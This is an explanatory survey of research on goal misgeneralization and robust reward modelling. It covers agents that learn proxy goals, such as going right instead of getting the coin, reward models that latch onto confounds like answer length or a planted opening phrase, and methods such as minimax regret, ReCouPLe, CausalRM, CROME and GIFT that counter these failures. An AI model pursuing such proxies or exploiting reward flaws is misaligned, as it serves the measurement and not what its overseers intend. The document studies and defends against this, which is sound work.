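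Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures in which some levels had a randomly placed coin. Moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels helped further. They tested no smaller share, so the minimum is unknown, but 2% was 2,000 levels, whereas the idealised learner needed about four. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere, so the variation does not have to cover every position. A maze game needed more variation. A mouse learned to go to the corner where the cheese had always been, and it kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

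Two hypotheses were also too few to describe what the CoinRun agent had learned. The agent had an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times the agent reached it. The critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to go right, and both goals fit the training levels as well as "get the coin" did.

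When several goals fit the training data, chance can determine which one an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* found that changing only the random seed used in training could change this preference. The Deep Value Benchmark uses the same method on language models, confounding a value with a surface preference and then separating them.

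### Making rare cases count

Only the number of splitting cases matters in the Bayesian calculation, but in ordinary reinforcement learning their share of the training data matters too. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why with a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Let an agent's score on each level lie between 0 and 1, and let a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels split the true goal from a proxy. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training stops once the average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, it can therefore stop with this agent whenever $\alpha\le\varepsilon$.

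They tested this in three maze games, varying the share of splitting levels from 0.001% to 10%. Standard training produced agents that pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. Much longer training in the third game helped only slightly.

Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the highest *regret*, which is the best achievable score minus the agent's own. A mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret on any level where it could have reached the cheese, so a program that searches for high-regret levels will find the levels that split the goals, even if no one has identified the proxy. In theory, if an agent's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of levels. In one game, every regret-based method they tried worked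 when 1% of the levels split the goals, a share at which standard training failed. The strongest version, which could edit levels and used the exact best score for each, worked at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000.

Outside a simulator, nobody knows the best possible score. When the program had to estimate it from the agent's past successes in the most complicated game, the level-editing method did worse than standard training. The methods also couldn't amplify splitting levels that never occurred, unless their edits could create them. And they rely on a reliable reward for every level the search finds. A program can check whether the mouse in a maze got the cheese. A hospital could search its records for cases where the pain monitor is likely to be wrong, but it would still need someone to determine how much pain those patients were in.

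Cases that separate a concept from its companions sometimes turn up by accident. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a task in which an agent makes ripples as it moves towards a goal cell. On a direct run, the water calms when the agent reaches the goal and stops, so calm water predicts success, although the water would calm wherever the agent stopped. In one version, random obstacles can halt the agent in the wrong cell, so the learner may see calm water without success. Dropping such interrupted runs from a dataset would remove its most useful examples.

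The formula for the odds also gives the same answer whatever order the comparisons arrive in, but trained networks do not. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek objects of a given colour and shape, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered the agents pairs of objects they had not faced in training. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't include them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned much less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could significantly change what the agent valued.

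This suggests collecting early the cases that separate the concept from its companions, before a system has settled on the face, though the evidence comes from small networks in toy mazes. It is also hard to predict which companion a system will learn. Shape tended to matter more than colour in these mazes, but the agent that chose the yellow gem had followed colour.

Late feedback may also be hampered if the network does not represent the intended concept. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained two programs to decide when a CoinRun agent should get help from an expert. The program that received the screen image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's representation, the internal activity that encoded the screen. It called the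 expert less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and seemed to be responding to ledges. The researchers concluded that the agent probably did not represent the coin at all. Feedback that only adjusts how a network weighs its existing features would then have little information about the coin to draw on.

### Asking people for their reasons

A choice between two options conveys at most one bit. If the nurse also gives a reason ("because her pulse settled after the painkiller"), the reason can distinguish the hypotheses even when the choice cannot. If people name the real basis of their choice 90% of the time and the confound otherwise, a stated reason provides as much evidence as a choice on a splitting pair, and the learner can get that evidence from any pair on the ward. To use it, the learner must already know what the words in the reason refer to.

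Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, built a method called ReCouPLe around this idea. A trainable network turns a robot's movements into a vector $\phi$. A fixed language model turns the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. The score is $r=\phi^\top\theta$. ReCouPLe splits $\phi$ into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

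$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}.$$

The score then splits into $r_\parallel=\phi_\parallel^\top\theta$ and $r_\perp=\phi_\perp^\top\theta$. As a two-dimensional example, let $\psi=(1,0)$ and $\theta=(0.8,0.6)$, and let movements A and B have vectors $(3,1)$ and $(1,2)$. A's total score is 3.0 and B's is 2.0. A scores higher along the reason (2.4 to 0.8), but B scores higher in the remainder (1.2 to 0.6).

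If a person prefers A for the stated reason, training applies the Bradley–Terry loss only to the difference in the reason's part of the score. A second term penalises any difference in the remainder, here by $(0.6-1.2)^2=0.36$, so that features outside the reason can't explain the choice. A third term keeps the reason's part from making up the whole score. A looser variant only requires the difference along the reason to be larger than the difference in the remainder.

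The main test used a simulated robot arm and two cubes, where the right action was always to handle the larger cube. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model scored the preferred movement higher in pairs of movements that were not in its training data. Random guessing would get 50%.

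| Training on picking and placing | Pick, same colours | Place, same colours | Pick, swapped | Place, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, one model per task | 98.0% | 100% | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Choices only, one model for both | 95.3% | 100% | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Reasons as an extra prediction target | 94.0% | 100% | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 99.3% | 100% | 82.0% | 94.0% |
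| ReCouPLe, looser version | 96.7% | 100% | 63.3% | 80.7% |

A designer who tested only with the training colours would see no sign of a problem. After the swap, only the strict version of ReCouPLe was clearly better than the rest. Training a model to predict the reasons as an extra output hardly helped. Removing the consistency term from ReCouPLe lowered average accuracy on swapped colours from 87.2% to 72.6%, close to the 71% of the shared model that never received a reason.

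These models received a list of each cube's size, colour and position. Relying on colour lowered accuracy more when models worked from camera images. The image-based model trained only on picking choices scored 16.7% after the swap, so it usually preferred the wrong cube. Strict ReCouPLe scored 70.7% when trained on two tasks and 96.0% when trained on four.

Adding reasons helped more than adding comparisons. In the picking task, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised the shared choices-only model's score on swapped colours from 57.3% to 69.3%. Strict ReCouPLe scored 73.3% with 200 comparisons and 91.3% with 2,000. It also kept most of its advantage when only a quarter of the choices came with a reason, scoring 78.3% with 1,000 comparisons.

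The words alone probably do not explain the whole result. In a single task where the larger cube is always red, the trainable network could encode redness along the direction for "the cube is larger" and still satisfy every term of the loss. But the same reason also accompanied the placing task, where the larger cube was blue. A network that encoded colour along that direction would have to reverse it between tasks, whereas size works in both. The shared reason therefore linked choices that had the same basis but opposite confounds. In a second image-based experiment, with background colour as the confound, the researchers again reversed the colours between tasks. The choices-only model trained on both tasks also had access to this contrast, but made little use of it. A hospital that collected reasons only on the general ward would not have this contrast.

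A program generated every choice in these experiments, with no human participants. In the cube tasks, the reason was always that the cube was larger. In further tests with several possible reasons, the program drew them in proportion to each component's contribution to the true reward, so every reason was honest and roughly accurate. A nurse, however, may judge which patient is more comfortable by looking at their faces and say "because he looks relaxed". ReCouPLe would then direct the score towards facial expression, which is the confound. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to obtain.

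### What the person had in mind

A nurse who does not know that a patient has had a muscle relaxant may think the patient is comfortable and leave him alone. If a learner assumes that the nurse knew, it will conclude that she doesn't mind this patient's pain. Her choice depends on both her values and what she believes about the situation, much as Wentworth's ideal agent values things inside its own model.

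Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, study this in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's rewards from what they do. The usual method assumes that the person plans well in the task as it really is, with dynamics $T$ that determine where each action leads. People often plan with a *construal* instead, a simplified picture $\tilde T$ that leaves out some of the details. The researchers therefore infer the reward $R$ and the construal together from the observed behaviour $\zeta$:

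$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T).$$

They also bound how much performance a learner can lose by ignoring the construal. The bound grows with the mismatch between $T$ and $\tilde T$, the size of the rewards, and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on future rewards. That last factor is 90 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 9,900 at $\gamma=0.99$, so even a small misunderstanding could matter a lot for long-term plans. The bound describes the worst case, and the typical loss may be much smaller.

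In their example, Alice wants coffee from a bakery in a closed courtyard. She could reach it through an unlocked building, but she doesn't realise the building is open, so she goes to a fast-food place instead. An observer who assumes she knows will think she prefers fast food. They turned this into mazes with a pink goal and a yellow one, where some blocks had light-coloured notches that a walker could pass through. One simulated walker preferred pink but treated every block as solid, and reached the pink goal in only one of three mazes. The standard method confidently inferred that it preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred that it preferred pink.

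The researchers then showed 100 people the same routes and asked whether the walker knew about the notches and whether they preferred pink. In the difficult case, 70% correctly said that the walker preferred pink. In the other three cases, between 98% and 99% got the preference right. The average human answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint model and at 0.76 with the standard one. With only four cases, the difficult one accounts for most of that difference. Asking about the notches may also have prompted participants to consider what the walker knew. Even so, 30% got the difficult case wrong, which is a reason for caution about using people's judgements of each other's values as a standard.

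The researchers made the joint method's task easier by specifying which misunderstanding to look for. Rane and colleagues say that a hand-coded list would be insufficient in real settings, where a person could be unaware of countless details. A longer list also brings back Armstrong's problem that many combinations of values and mistakes fit the same behaviour. If the walker had never reached the pink goal, it would have been much harder to tell whether the walker preferred yellow or didn't see the notches.

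### Cost, and what each method takes for granted

| Feedback | Main cost | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on splitting cases | Finding or staging the cases | Judges the concept correctly even when the surface feature is misleading |
| Regret-based search | A simulator and extra computation | Can supply a correct reward for any case the search finds |
| Choices with reasons | Time to explain | Knows the real basis of the choice and states it |
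| Joint inference of values and construals | A list of possible construals, and inference over them | Plans sensibly within one of the listed construals |

Splitting cases are expensive for the hospital to collect mainly if it waits for them to appear at random. If they make up 1% of the data, it would have to pay for about 400 comparisons to get four useful ones. The drug chart already shows who has had a relaxant, so staff could select those patients directly. They would still have to collect those patients' own reports afterwards.

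Asking people to explain their choices can be a quicker way to separate the concept from its companions. If explaining a choice takes three times as long as making it, asking for a reason on a quarter of the comparisons adds 75% to the labelling time. Reasons are most useful when the person can see and name the functional property, as someone comparing two cubes can. They help little when the person can't see it, as with a nurse who can observe only a patient's slack face. Causal reward models don't require explanations, because their training objective is meant to remove the surface feature's influence. A learner that has narrowed the candidates down to two can also ask the person which one they mean.

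Construals matter most when the feedback is ordinary behaviour, such as which patients the nurses check on, because nobody has asked the nurses to explain their choices. The hospital can replace some of the inference with records. If the system logs whether a nurse had opened the drug chart before she decided, a learner no longer has to infer whether she knew about the relaxant.

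## Building a reward that follows function

Designers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes how a learned reward can score almost perfectly on held-out data by relying on confounds, then produce bad behaviour when a system optimises it. Held-out recordings from the general ward would not reveal that a model is scoring faces.

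One approach, used in CausalRM, is to try to build the reward model so that surface features don't affect the score. Another, used in GIFT, is to leave the reward as it is and translate each unfamiliar thing into a familiar one that plays the same role.

### Splitting the representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a causal graph in which a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ together determine two groups of features. The causal factors $z^c$ determine how good the answer is, and the non-causal factors $z^{nc}$ are everything else, such as its length. In an ordinary reward model, both groups affect the predicted reward. The paper's method, CausalRM, is meant to remove the effect of $z^{nc}$, so that changing only an answer's length would not change its score.

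A language model first condenses the prompt and answer into a vector $h$. An encoder then turns $h$ into two codes, with 128 numbers for $z^c$ and 512 for $z^{nc}$, and a linear layer computes the score from $z^c$ alone. This arrangement doesn't guarantee much by itself, because the encoder could put length into $z^c$ along with everything else. The training objective therefore has five terms:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda^{c}_{\text{KL}}\mathcal L^{c}_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_{\text{rec}}\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}+\lambda^{nc}_{\text{KL}}\mathcal L^{nc}_{\text{KL}}-\lambda_{\text{adv}}\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}.$$

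The first term, $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$, is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, computed from $z^c$.

The second, $\mathcal L^{c}_{\text{KL}}$, penalizes the information $z^c$ carries about $h$. The encoder describes each answer's $z^c$ by a normal distribution, and the penalty measures how far that distribution is from a fixed standard normal. It is zero when every answer gets the standard distribution, because $z^c$ then reveals nothing about $h$. $\mathcal L^{nc}_{\text{KL}}$ is the same penalty on $z^{nc}$.

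$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared error of a decoder's reconstruction of $h$ from both codes. It discourages the encoder from discarding information that the score doesn't need.

The last term, $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$, is the loss of a second scorer trained to predict people's choices from $z^{nc}$ alone. Training adjusts this scorer to lower its loss, but a "gradient reversal layer" flips the sign of the gradient before it reaches the encoder, so training changes $z^{nc}$ to raise that loss. If $z^{nc}$ contains no information about people's choices, the scorer can do no better than assign each option in a pair a probability of one half, for a loss of $\ln 2\approx0.69$.

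This last term removes from $z^{nc}$ whatever predicts the label, including a confound such as facial tension on the ward. The reconstruction term penalises losing this information altogether, so it can only go into $z^c$, which feeds the score. The last term therefore doesn't remove confounds from the score, because the objective sorts features by whether they predict the training labels, regardless of whether they matter.

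### Length, a planted phrase and an edited answer

Yang and colleagues trained CausalRM on pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions, and separately on human judgements of dialogue. They compared it with a standard reward model, with GoalRM, which learns its representation by contrasting preferred and rejected answers, and with InfoRM, which has a single, unsplit compressed code. Except in the last column, the figures below are percentages of pairs in which the model scored the right answer higher.

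| Reward model | Maths, familiar sources | Maths, new sources | Dialogue, familiar | Dialogue, new | Dialogue with planted phrase | Score fell when answer became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9 | 83.0 | 70.6 | 59.7 | 59.2 | 65.0 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 82.2 | 71.1 | 60.7 | 62.2 | 70.1 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 59.8 | 66.8 | 29.1 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 | 70.6 | 86.1 |

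The improvement on ordinary comparisons is small, one to three points over the best rival. The differences are larger on tests aimed at particular features.

To test for length bias, the researchers sorted the preferred mathematical solutions into bins by length and compared the average normalised score in each. The bin averages had a standard deviation of 0.03 with CausalRM, compared with 0.14 without the split into two codes and 0.13 without the second scorer. Two methods designed to remove the effect of length had standard deviations of 0.12 (ODIN) and 0.09 (a regulariser based on maximum mean discrepancy). The other reward models mostly favoured shorter solutions, the opposite of the familiar bias towards long answers. The researchers did not run a similar test on dialogue, where a longer answer is sometimes better because it includes more of what the person needs.

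The researchers planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. They call this a test of sycophancy, though the phrase is a fixed opening and doesn't agree with anything the user has said. The phrase appeared only on the preferred answer in 64% of pairs ($0.8\times0.8$) and only on the rejected answer in 4%. A model that used only the phrase and guessed on the remaining 32% would be right 80% of the time, which is better than any of these models did on the original dialogue data.

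In the test, each answer had a 30% chance of carrying the phrase regardless of quality, so exactly one answer carried it in 42% of pairs. A model with 70.6% accuracy would lose about nine points if it always scored the answer with the phrase higher in those pairs. The standard model lost 11.4 points and CausalRM lost 1.7.

This result is better than one would expect from the objective. Using the phrase would lower $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ by roughly 0.3 per pair. Suppose the encoder stored the phrase in one number of $z^c$, with a mean of $+1$ if it is present and $-1$ if it is absent, and a standard deviation of 0.5. The information penalty would be about 0.82 per answer, or 1.64 per pair. Yang and colleagues gave that penalty a weight of 0.001, so storing the phrase would add about 0.0016 to the loss, less than a hundredth of the reduction in $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$. Their ablations,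 which removed one part at a time, show that the parts matter. Without either information penalty, accuracy on this test fell to 46.0%, below chance. But the ablations don't explain how training distinguished the phrase from quality, and the result might not hold for another surface feature. The paper also names style as something to remove, but reports no test of it.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) tests a related method by planting phrases of agreement, such as "Yes, you are right", alongside correct answers in the training data. It uses a reward model trained on the same data without the planted phrases as a reference, so comparing against it directly shows what the bias changed. The method held up better than a plain reward model when the link between agreement and correctness changed.

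The last column of the table comes from changing a functional property of solutions to math problems. The researchers took correct solutions and replaced only the final boxed answer with a wrong one. CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases. When they replaced a wrong answer with the right one, its score rose in 86.6% of cases. InfoRM's score moved in the right direction less than 30% of the time. A language model trained against InfoRM often left out the boxed answer, and its accuracy on familiar problems fell from 66.9% to 48.0%.

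But a correct final answer is itself an anchor. The second kind of edit changes only the last line and leaves the faulty working as it was, and a higher score then counts as success. That is right if people want correct answers, but a teacher who wants sound reasoning would object.

### Editing answers along named qualities

CausalRM has to find the causal features from the comparisons, whereas CROME, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to identify them. The paper assumes that the true reward depends only on the question and a few causal attributes of the answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance. Spurious attributes, such as formatting, may be numerous and unknown. The paper also assumes that the relation between causal attributes and reward stays the same when the labellers or answer writers change,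 while correlations involving spurious attributes may change.

An "oracle" language model lists the causal attributes for a question, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them while changing as little else as possible. For instance, it might add a false claim about antibodies to a sound explanation of how vaccines work, keeping the length, tone and layout the same. The original and the rewrite form a new training pair, and the more accurate version is labelled as better. Each rewrite is an approximate counterfactual, an estimate of what the answer would have been if only its accuracy had differed.

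Rewriting often changes other things too. A clearer explanation may also be longer, and the reward model could learn to score the length. The researchers therefore take the same two answers and attach them to an unrelated question, about train timetables, say. Neither answer is any use now, so they label the pair a tie. For a tie, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\bigl[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\bigr],$$

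where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. It is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. If the vaccine answers scored 2.0 and 0.5 as replies about trains, the loss would be 0.95, and training would pull the scores together. The full objective adds this to the Bradley–Terry loss on the original and rewritten pairs.

This reasoning has a gap. The ties train the model not to reward length when both answers are irrelevant, but a flexible network could learn that and still reward length whenever the answers are on topic. The evidence on whether it does is encouraging but incomplete. With a 9-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly, CROME raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%, while an earlier augmentation method, RRM, reached 82.5%. On reWordBench, which makes changes that shouldn't affect an answer's quality, such as paraphrasing,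 CROME did better than its rivals on 21 of 23 kinds of change. It still lost 19.8% of its RewardBench accuracy there, hardly less than RRM's 21.5%. It also did worse than RRM on some categories, including difficult chat questions with a Bradley–Terry model.

CROME's theory gives a reason to expect some robustness to unknown surface features. In an idealised model, the error in recovering the true reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. The model assumes perfect counterfactuals and that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. Srivastava and colleagues say elsewhere that such changes do happen, and the ties are partly meant to handle them.

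### What the designers have to know already

The two methods need different prior knowledge. For CROME, a person or a model has to name the causal attributes and be able to change them one at a time, but nobody has to list the spurious ones. That suits text, which a language model can rewrite, better than it suits the hospital, where staff can't produce a recording of the same patient with less pain and everything else unchanged. A video generator asked for "the same patient in more pain" would very likely add a grimace, and the reward model would then learn the confound more strongly than before.

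ODIN and the discrepancy regulariser instead need the name of the surface feature to remove. ReCouPLe needs the person who made the choice to state a reason for it.

CausalRM's main practical attraction is that it needs no list. Yang and colleagues' theorem indicates that the knowledge has to come instead from differences between the environments that supply the data. They prove that the causal factor can be recovered, up to a relabelling that loses no information, if three conditions hold. The data must come from several environments whose spurious features differ enough that any group of cases defined partly by a spurious feature is more common in some environments than in others. The learned code must have the same distribution in every environment, and it must contain everything needed to predict the reward.

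The general ward is a single environment, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Adding data from intensive care might not help, because the theorem assumes that environments differ only in their spurious features, and intensive care may also have more patients in pain. If so, a code with the same distribution in both places could not track pain. The training objective also doesn't distinguish between environments, so it does nothing to make the code's distribution the same in both.

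*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar requirement from causal inference. One of its assumptions, *positivity*, is roughly that every relevant kind of case has some chance of appearing in the data. The ward doesn't meet this assumption, because paralysed patients have no chance of appearing there. Another assumption, *unconfoundedness*, fails when a person's expertise affects both which cases they judge and what they prefer. Intensive-care nurses see the paralysed patients and also know more about relaxants, so a difference between their choices and the ward nurses' choices could come from the patients or from the nurses' expertise.

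### When a removed bias comes back elsewhere

If the designers know that the reward depends on the face and successfully subtract its influence, the score may then depend more on the voice, which a muscle relaxant also disables.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show this kind of displacement in a language model. They trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token (roughly, a word or part of one). With the heaviest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy where they had started, so the penalty was responsible.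 Accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed, so a designer who checked only length and multiple-choice results would have concluded that the penalty worked.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere or removed too much, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer. The outcome depends on the answers the system later produces, and those depend on the model that training starts from. The proof constructs starting models that lead to different outcomes with the same corrected reward and identical test results. To tell the outcomes apart, testers have to train models or select answers using the reward before and after the correction, then measure both the true reward and the other surface features in the resulting answers. None of the 30 published works on mitigation that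 Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had worked.

CausalRM isn't a correction for one named feature, so the theorem does not cover it directly, but the same worry applies. Its length and phrase tests both used fixed sets of answers. Yang and colleagues did go on to train language models against it, and on familiar mathematics problems the result was 74.0% accurate, compared with 67.8% for the standard reward model. They did not report whether traits such as confidence changed. (What happens when a system pushes harder on a reward is the problem of overoptimisation.)

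### Mapping new things to familiar ones

CausalRM and CROME both change the reward model. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, keep the old one and change its input.

In their running example, a person teaches a robot to pack a bag for an art class by putting a paintbrush in it. From the demonstrations, the robot learns a reward $R_\theta(\xi)=\theta\cdot\phi(\xi)$, where $\xi$ is a movement from start to finish and $\phi$ lists features such as the distance between objects. In a toy version with one feature, $\phi$ is how close the paintbrush ends up to the bag, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its weight $\theta$ is 2. A movement that ends at 0.9 scores 1.8.

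Next time, the table has molding clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber, but no paintbrush. The toy reward has no feature for any of these objects, so it scores every movement 0. A more flexible reward might give the movements arbitrary scores.

GIFT first infers what the person was trying to do. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the preferred movements $\mathcal D_H$ and some reference movements $\mathcal D_{\neg H}$, such as those of a planner that always takes the shortest path. It sees them as lists of named measurements and has to explain the difference:

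$$\hat\omega=J(\mathcal D_H,\mathcal D_{\neg H}).$$

Here $J$ is the language model and $\hat\omega$ is its plain-language summary of the intent. The model is prompted to list three possible motives in order of likelihood, and to use categories rather than particular objects, for example "pack art supplies" instead of "pack the paintbrush".

The intent then determines what counts as similar. $\mathcal K(s,s'\mid\hat\omega)$ is a number from 0 to 1 for how alike a training state $s$ and a new state $s'$ are for the purpose $\hat\omega$. GIFT replaces each new state with its closest match,

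$$f_{\hat\omega}(s')=\arg\max_{s\in\mathcal S^{\text{train}}}\mathcal K(s,s'\mid\hat\omega),$$

and applies the old reward to the result, $\tilde R_\theta(\xi'\mid\hat\omega)=R_\theta(f_{\hat\omega}(\xi'))$. In practice the language model makes a yes-or-no judgement about each object. If the object plays a relevant role, it takes the place of a training object, and otherwise it becomes a "distractor". The robot's own position stays as it was.

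The clay therefore counts as a paintbrush in the reward, and bringing it to 0.9 scores 1.8. The toothbrush and the scrubber become distractors and still score 0. A system that matched objects by appearance would pick the scrubber, which looks like a paintbrush, and one that matched them by name would pick the toothbrush. The right match also depends on the purpose. If the intent were "set aside painting supplies", the clay would be a distractor too, while watercolours and an easel would match the brush.

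### The robot experiments

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with a robot arm. The robot had to keep liquids away from things that water would damage, sweep paper items away from a spill, pack a backpack, and put things in a drawer. The last two tasks each had two possible intents, such as storing valuables or storing electronics. The researchers describe over 50 unseen objects in one place, but elsewhere they give over 50 as the total, split again into training and test objects for each task.

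The evaluation measured how often each method picked the preferred movement from a pair, counting a tie as half a point, over 250 pairs per scene and three random seeds. GIFT did best on every task, beating the next best method by about 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and about 7% on the other two. A known reward function generated the preferences in simulation, so no person judged the movements.

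Two of the other methods measured similarity with neural representations of pictures or words, and they failed in the way the paintbrush example suggests. For valuables, where training had used a diamond ring, they rated a paper ring as very similar and a laptop as dissimilar. The researchers even set the cut-offs for these methods using the correct test labels, but this only exchanged one kind of error for another, since no cut-off can accept the laptop and reject the paper ring if the paper ring scores higher.

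The third comparison is more informative about the role of intent. It prompted the same language model to match objects by common sense, without the inferred motives or the groupings derived from them. This version did worse than GIFT, mainly because it treated relevant objects as distractors. A model can use common sense to work out what clay is for, but someone packing a bag might be collecting art supplies, metal objects or things for a child, and the names of the objects aren't enough to determine which.

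The researchers also repeated two of the tasks with a physical Franka arm. They inferred the intent from movements of the real robot, then scored sets of four possible movements, each with a different held-out object. GIFT favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone, as the person wanted, and treated the confounding objects as distractors. The trial shows that intents inferred from physical demonstrations can be used to rank movements sensibly. However, each set contained only four prepared options, and the paper does not report how many tasks were completed.

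Demonstrations can leave the intent open, just as comparisons can leave a concept open. Loading a paintbrush fits "pack art supplies" and "pack painting supplies" equally well. If the demonstrations include nothing else, the inferred intent, and so whether the clay gets packed, depends on the language model's assumptions about what people usually want. Amin and colleagues scored how similar the wording of the inferred intents was in meaning to that of the true ones. The inferred intents came closer than a weak baseline, a generic statement like "the human prefers to move objects".

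### Does the error bound help?

Replacing one object with another might distort the reward, and an appendix to the paper offers a bound on how much. It assumes that the learned reward is *Lipschitz*, meaning that it can't change faster than some constant $L$ times the dissimilarity between two states:

$$|R_\theta(s)-R_\theta(s')|\le L\,\bigl(1-\mathcal K(s,s'\mid\hat\omega)\bigr).$$

Adding this up over the steps $t$ of a movement gives

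$$|\tilde R_\theta(\xi'\mid\hat\omega)-R_\theta(\xi')|\le L\sum_t\bigl(1-\mathcal K(f_{\hat\omega}(s'_t),s'_t\mid\hat\omega)\bigr).$$

The algebra is correct, but the left-hand side compares the wrong scores. $\tilde R_\theta(\xi'\mid\hat\omega)$ is the score after mapping, and $R_\theta(\xi')$ is the score the old reward gives the unfamiliar movement directly. The paper's reason for using GIFT is that this second score is unreliable, so being close to it is not evidence that the mapped score is right.

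The assumption fails in the toy example. The language model rates clay and paintbrush as equivalent for the purpose, so $\mathcal K=1$ and the right-hand side is zero. The scores are 1.8 with the mapping and 0 without it, so the difference exceeds the bound for every value of $L$. If the assumption held for a perfect match, the old reward would already give clay the paintbrush's score and the mapping would be unnecessary, so GIFT is useful in the cases where the assumption is false.

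A designer would want to know how far the mapped score is from $R^*$, what the person actually wants. If the two are on the same scale, then for a single state

$$|R_\theta(f(s'))-R^*(s')|\le|R_\theta(f(s'))-R^*(f(s'))|+|R^*(f(s'))-R^*(s')|.$$

The first part is the learned reward's error on a familiar state, which the designer can estimate by asking the person about paintbrushes. The second is the difference between how much the person values a paintbrush in the bag and clay in the bag. Bounding this difference would require a similarity measure based on the true intent, but GIFT has only its own estimate, $\hat\omega$.

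This matters most when GIFT is confidently wrong. Suppose the person wanted only painting supplies, but the language model inferred "pack art supplies". It matches the clay to the paintbrush with $\mathcal K=1$, so the error bound is zero even though the robot packs clay the person didn't want. If the model mistakenly matched the toothbrush to the paintbrush, the bound would also be zero. The same model makes and scores each match, and because the scores are binary, every match it accepts gets a perfect score. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure is binary and suggest continuous alternatives, such as the model's stated confidence. A confidence score could flag doubtful matches if it were well calibrated, but it would still measure similarity under the inferred intent.

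The GIFT paper acknowledges other limits. The language model may describe an intent too broadly or too narrowly, and GIFT neither calibrates its confidence nor abstains when uncertain. The experiments also provided symbolic descriptions of the objects, which a real robot would have to derive from its camera. Errors in that step could cause failures that the experiments didn't explore.

GIFT depends heavily on that last assumption. A language model can infer from the words "molding clay" what the thing is for, but it can't infer from "paralysed patient, pulse 120" whether the patient is in pain. To reuse the ward's reward in intensive care, GIFT would have to match her either to a ward patient who was suffering or to one who was resting, and choosing between them is the judgement the hospital wanted the system to make.

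## Teaching a language model the reasons behind its values

GIFT relies on a language model to guess the purpose of a demonstration. That purpose is also ambiguous when the language model is itself the learner. Developers commonly teach it good conduct through *demonstrations*, which here are example conversations in which an assistant behaves as they want. These conversations show what the assistant did, but not which value it was acting on.

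If the hospital trains a chat assistant on conversations in which the assistant urges staff to check on patients who have gone quiet, it could learn to care about pain or to protect the hospital from lawsuits. Either value would lead it to urge the same check in every training conversation. But when a paralysed patient's paperwork is complete and she may still be suffering, an assistant that cares about pain would urge a check, while one that only protects the hospital from lawsuits might not.

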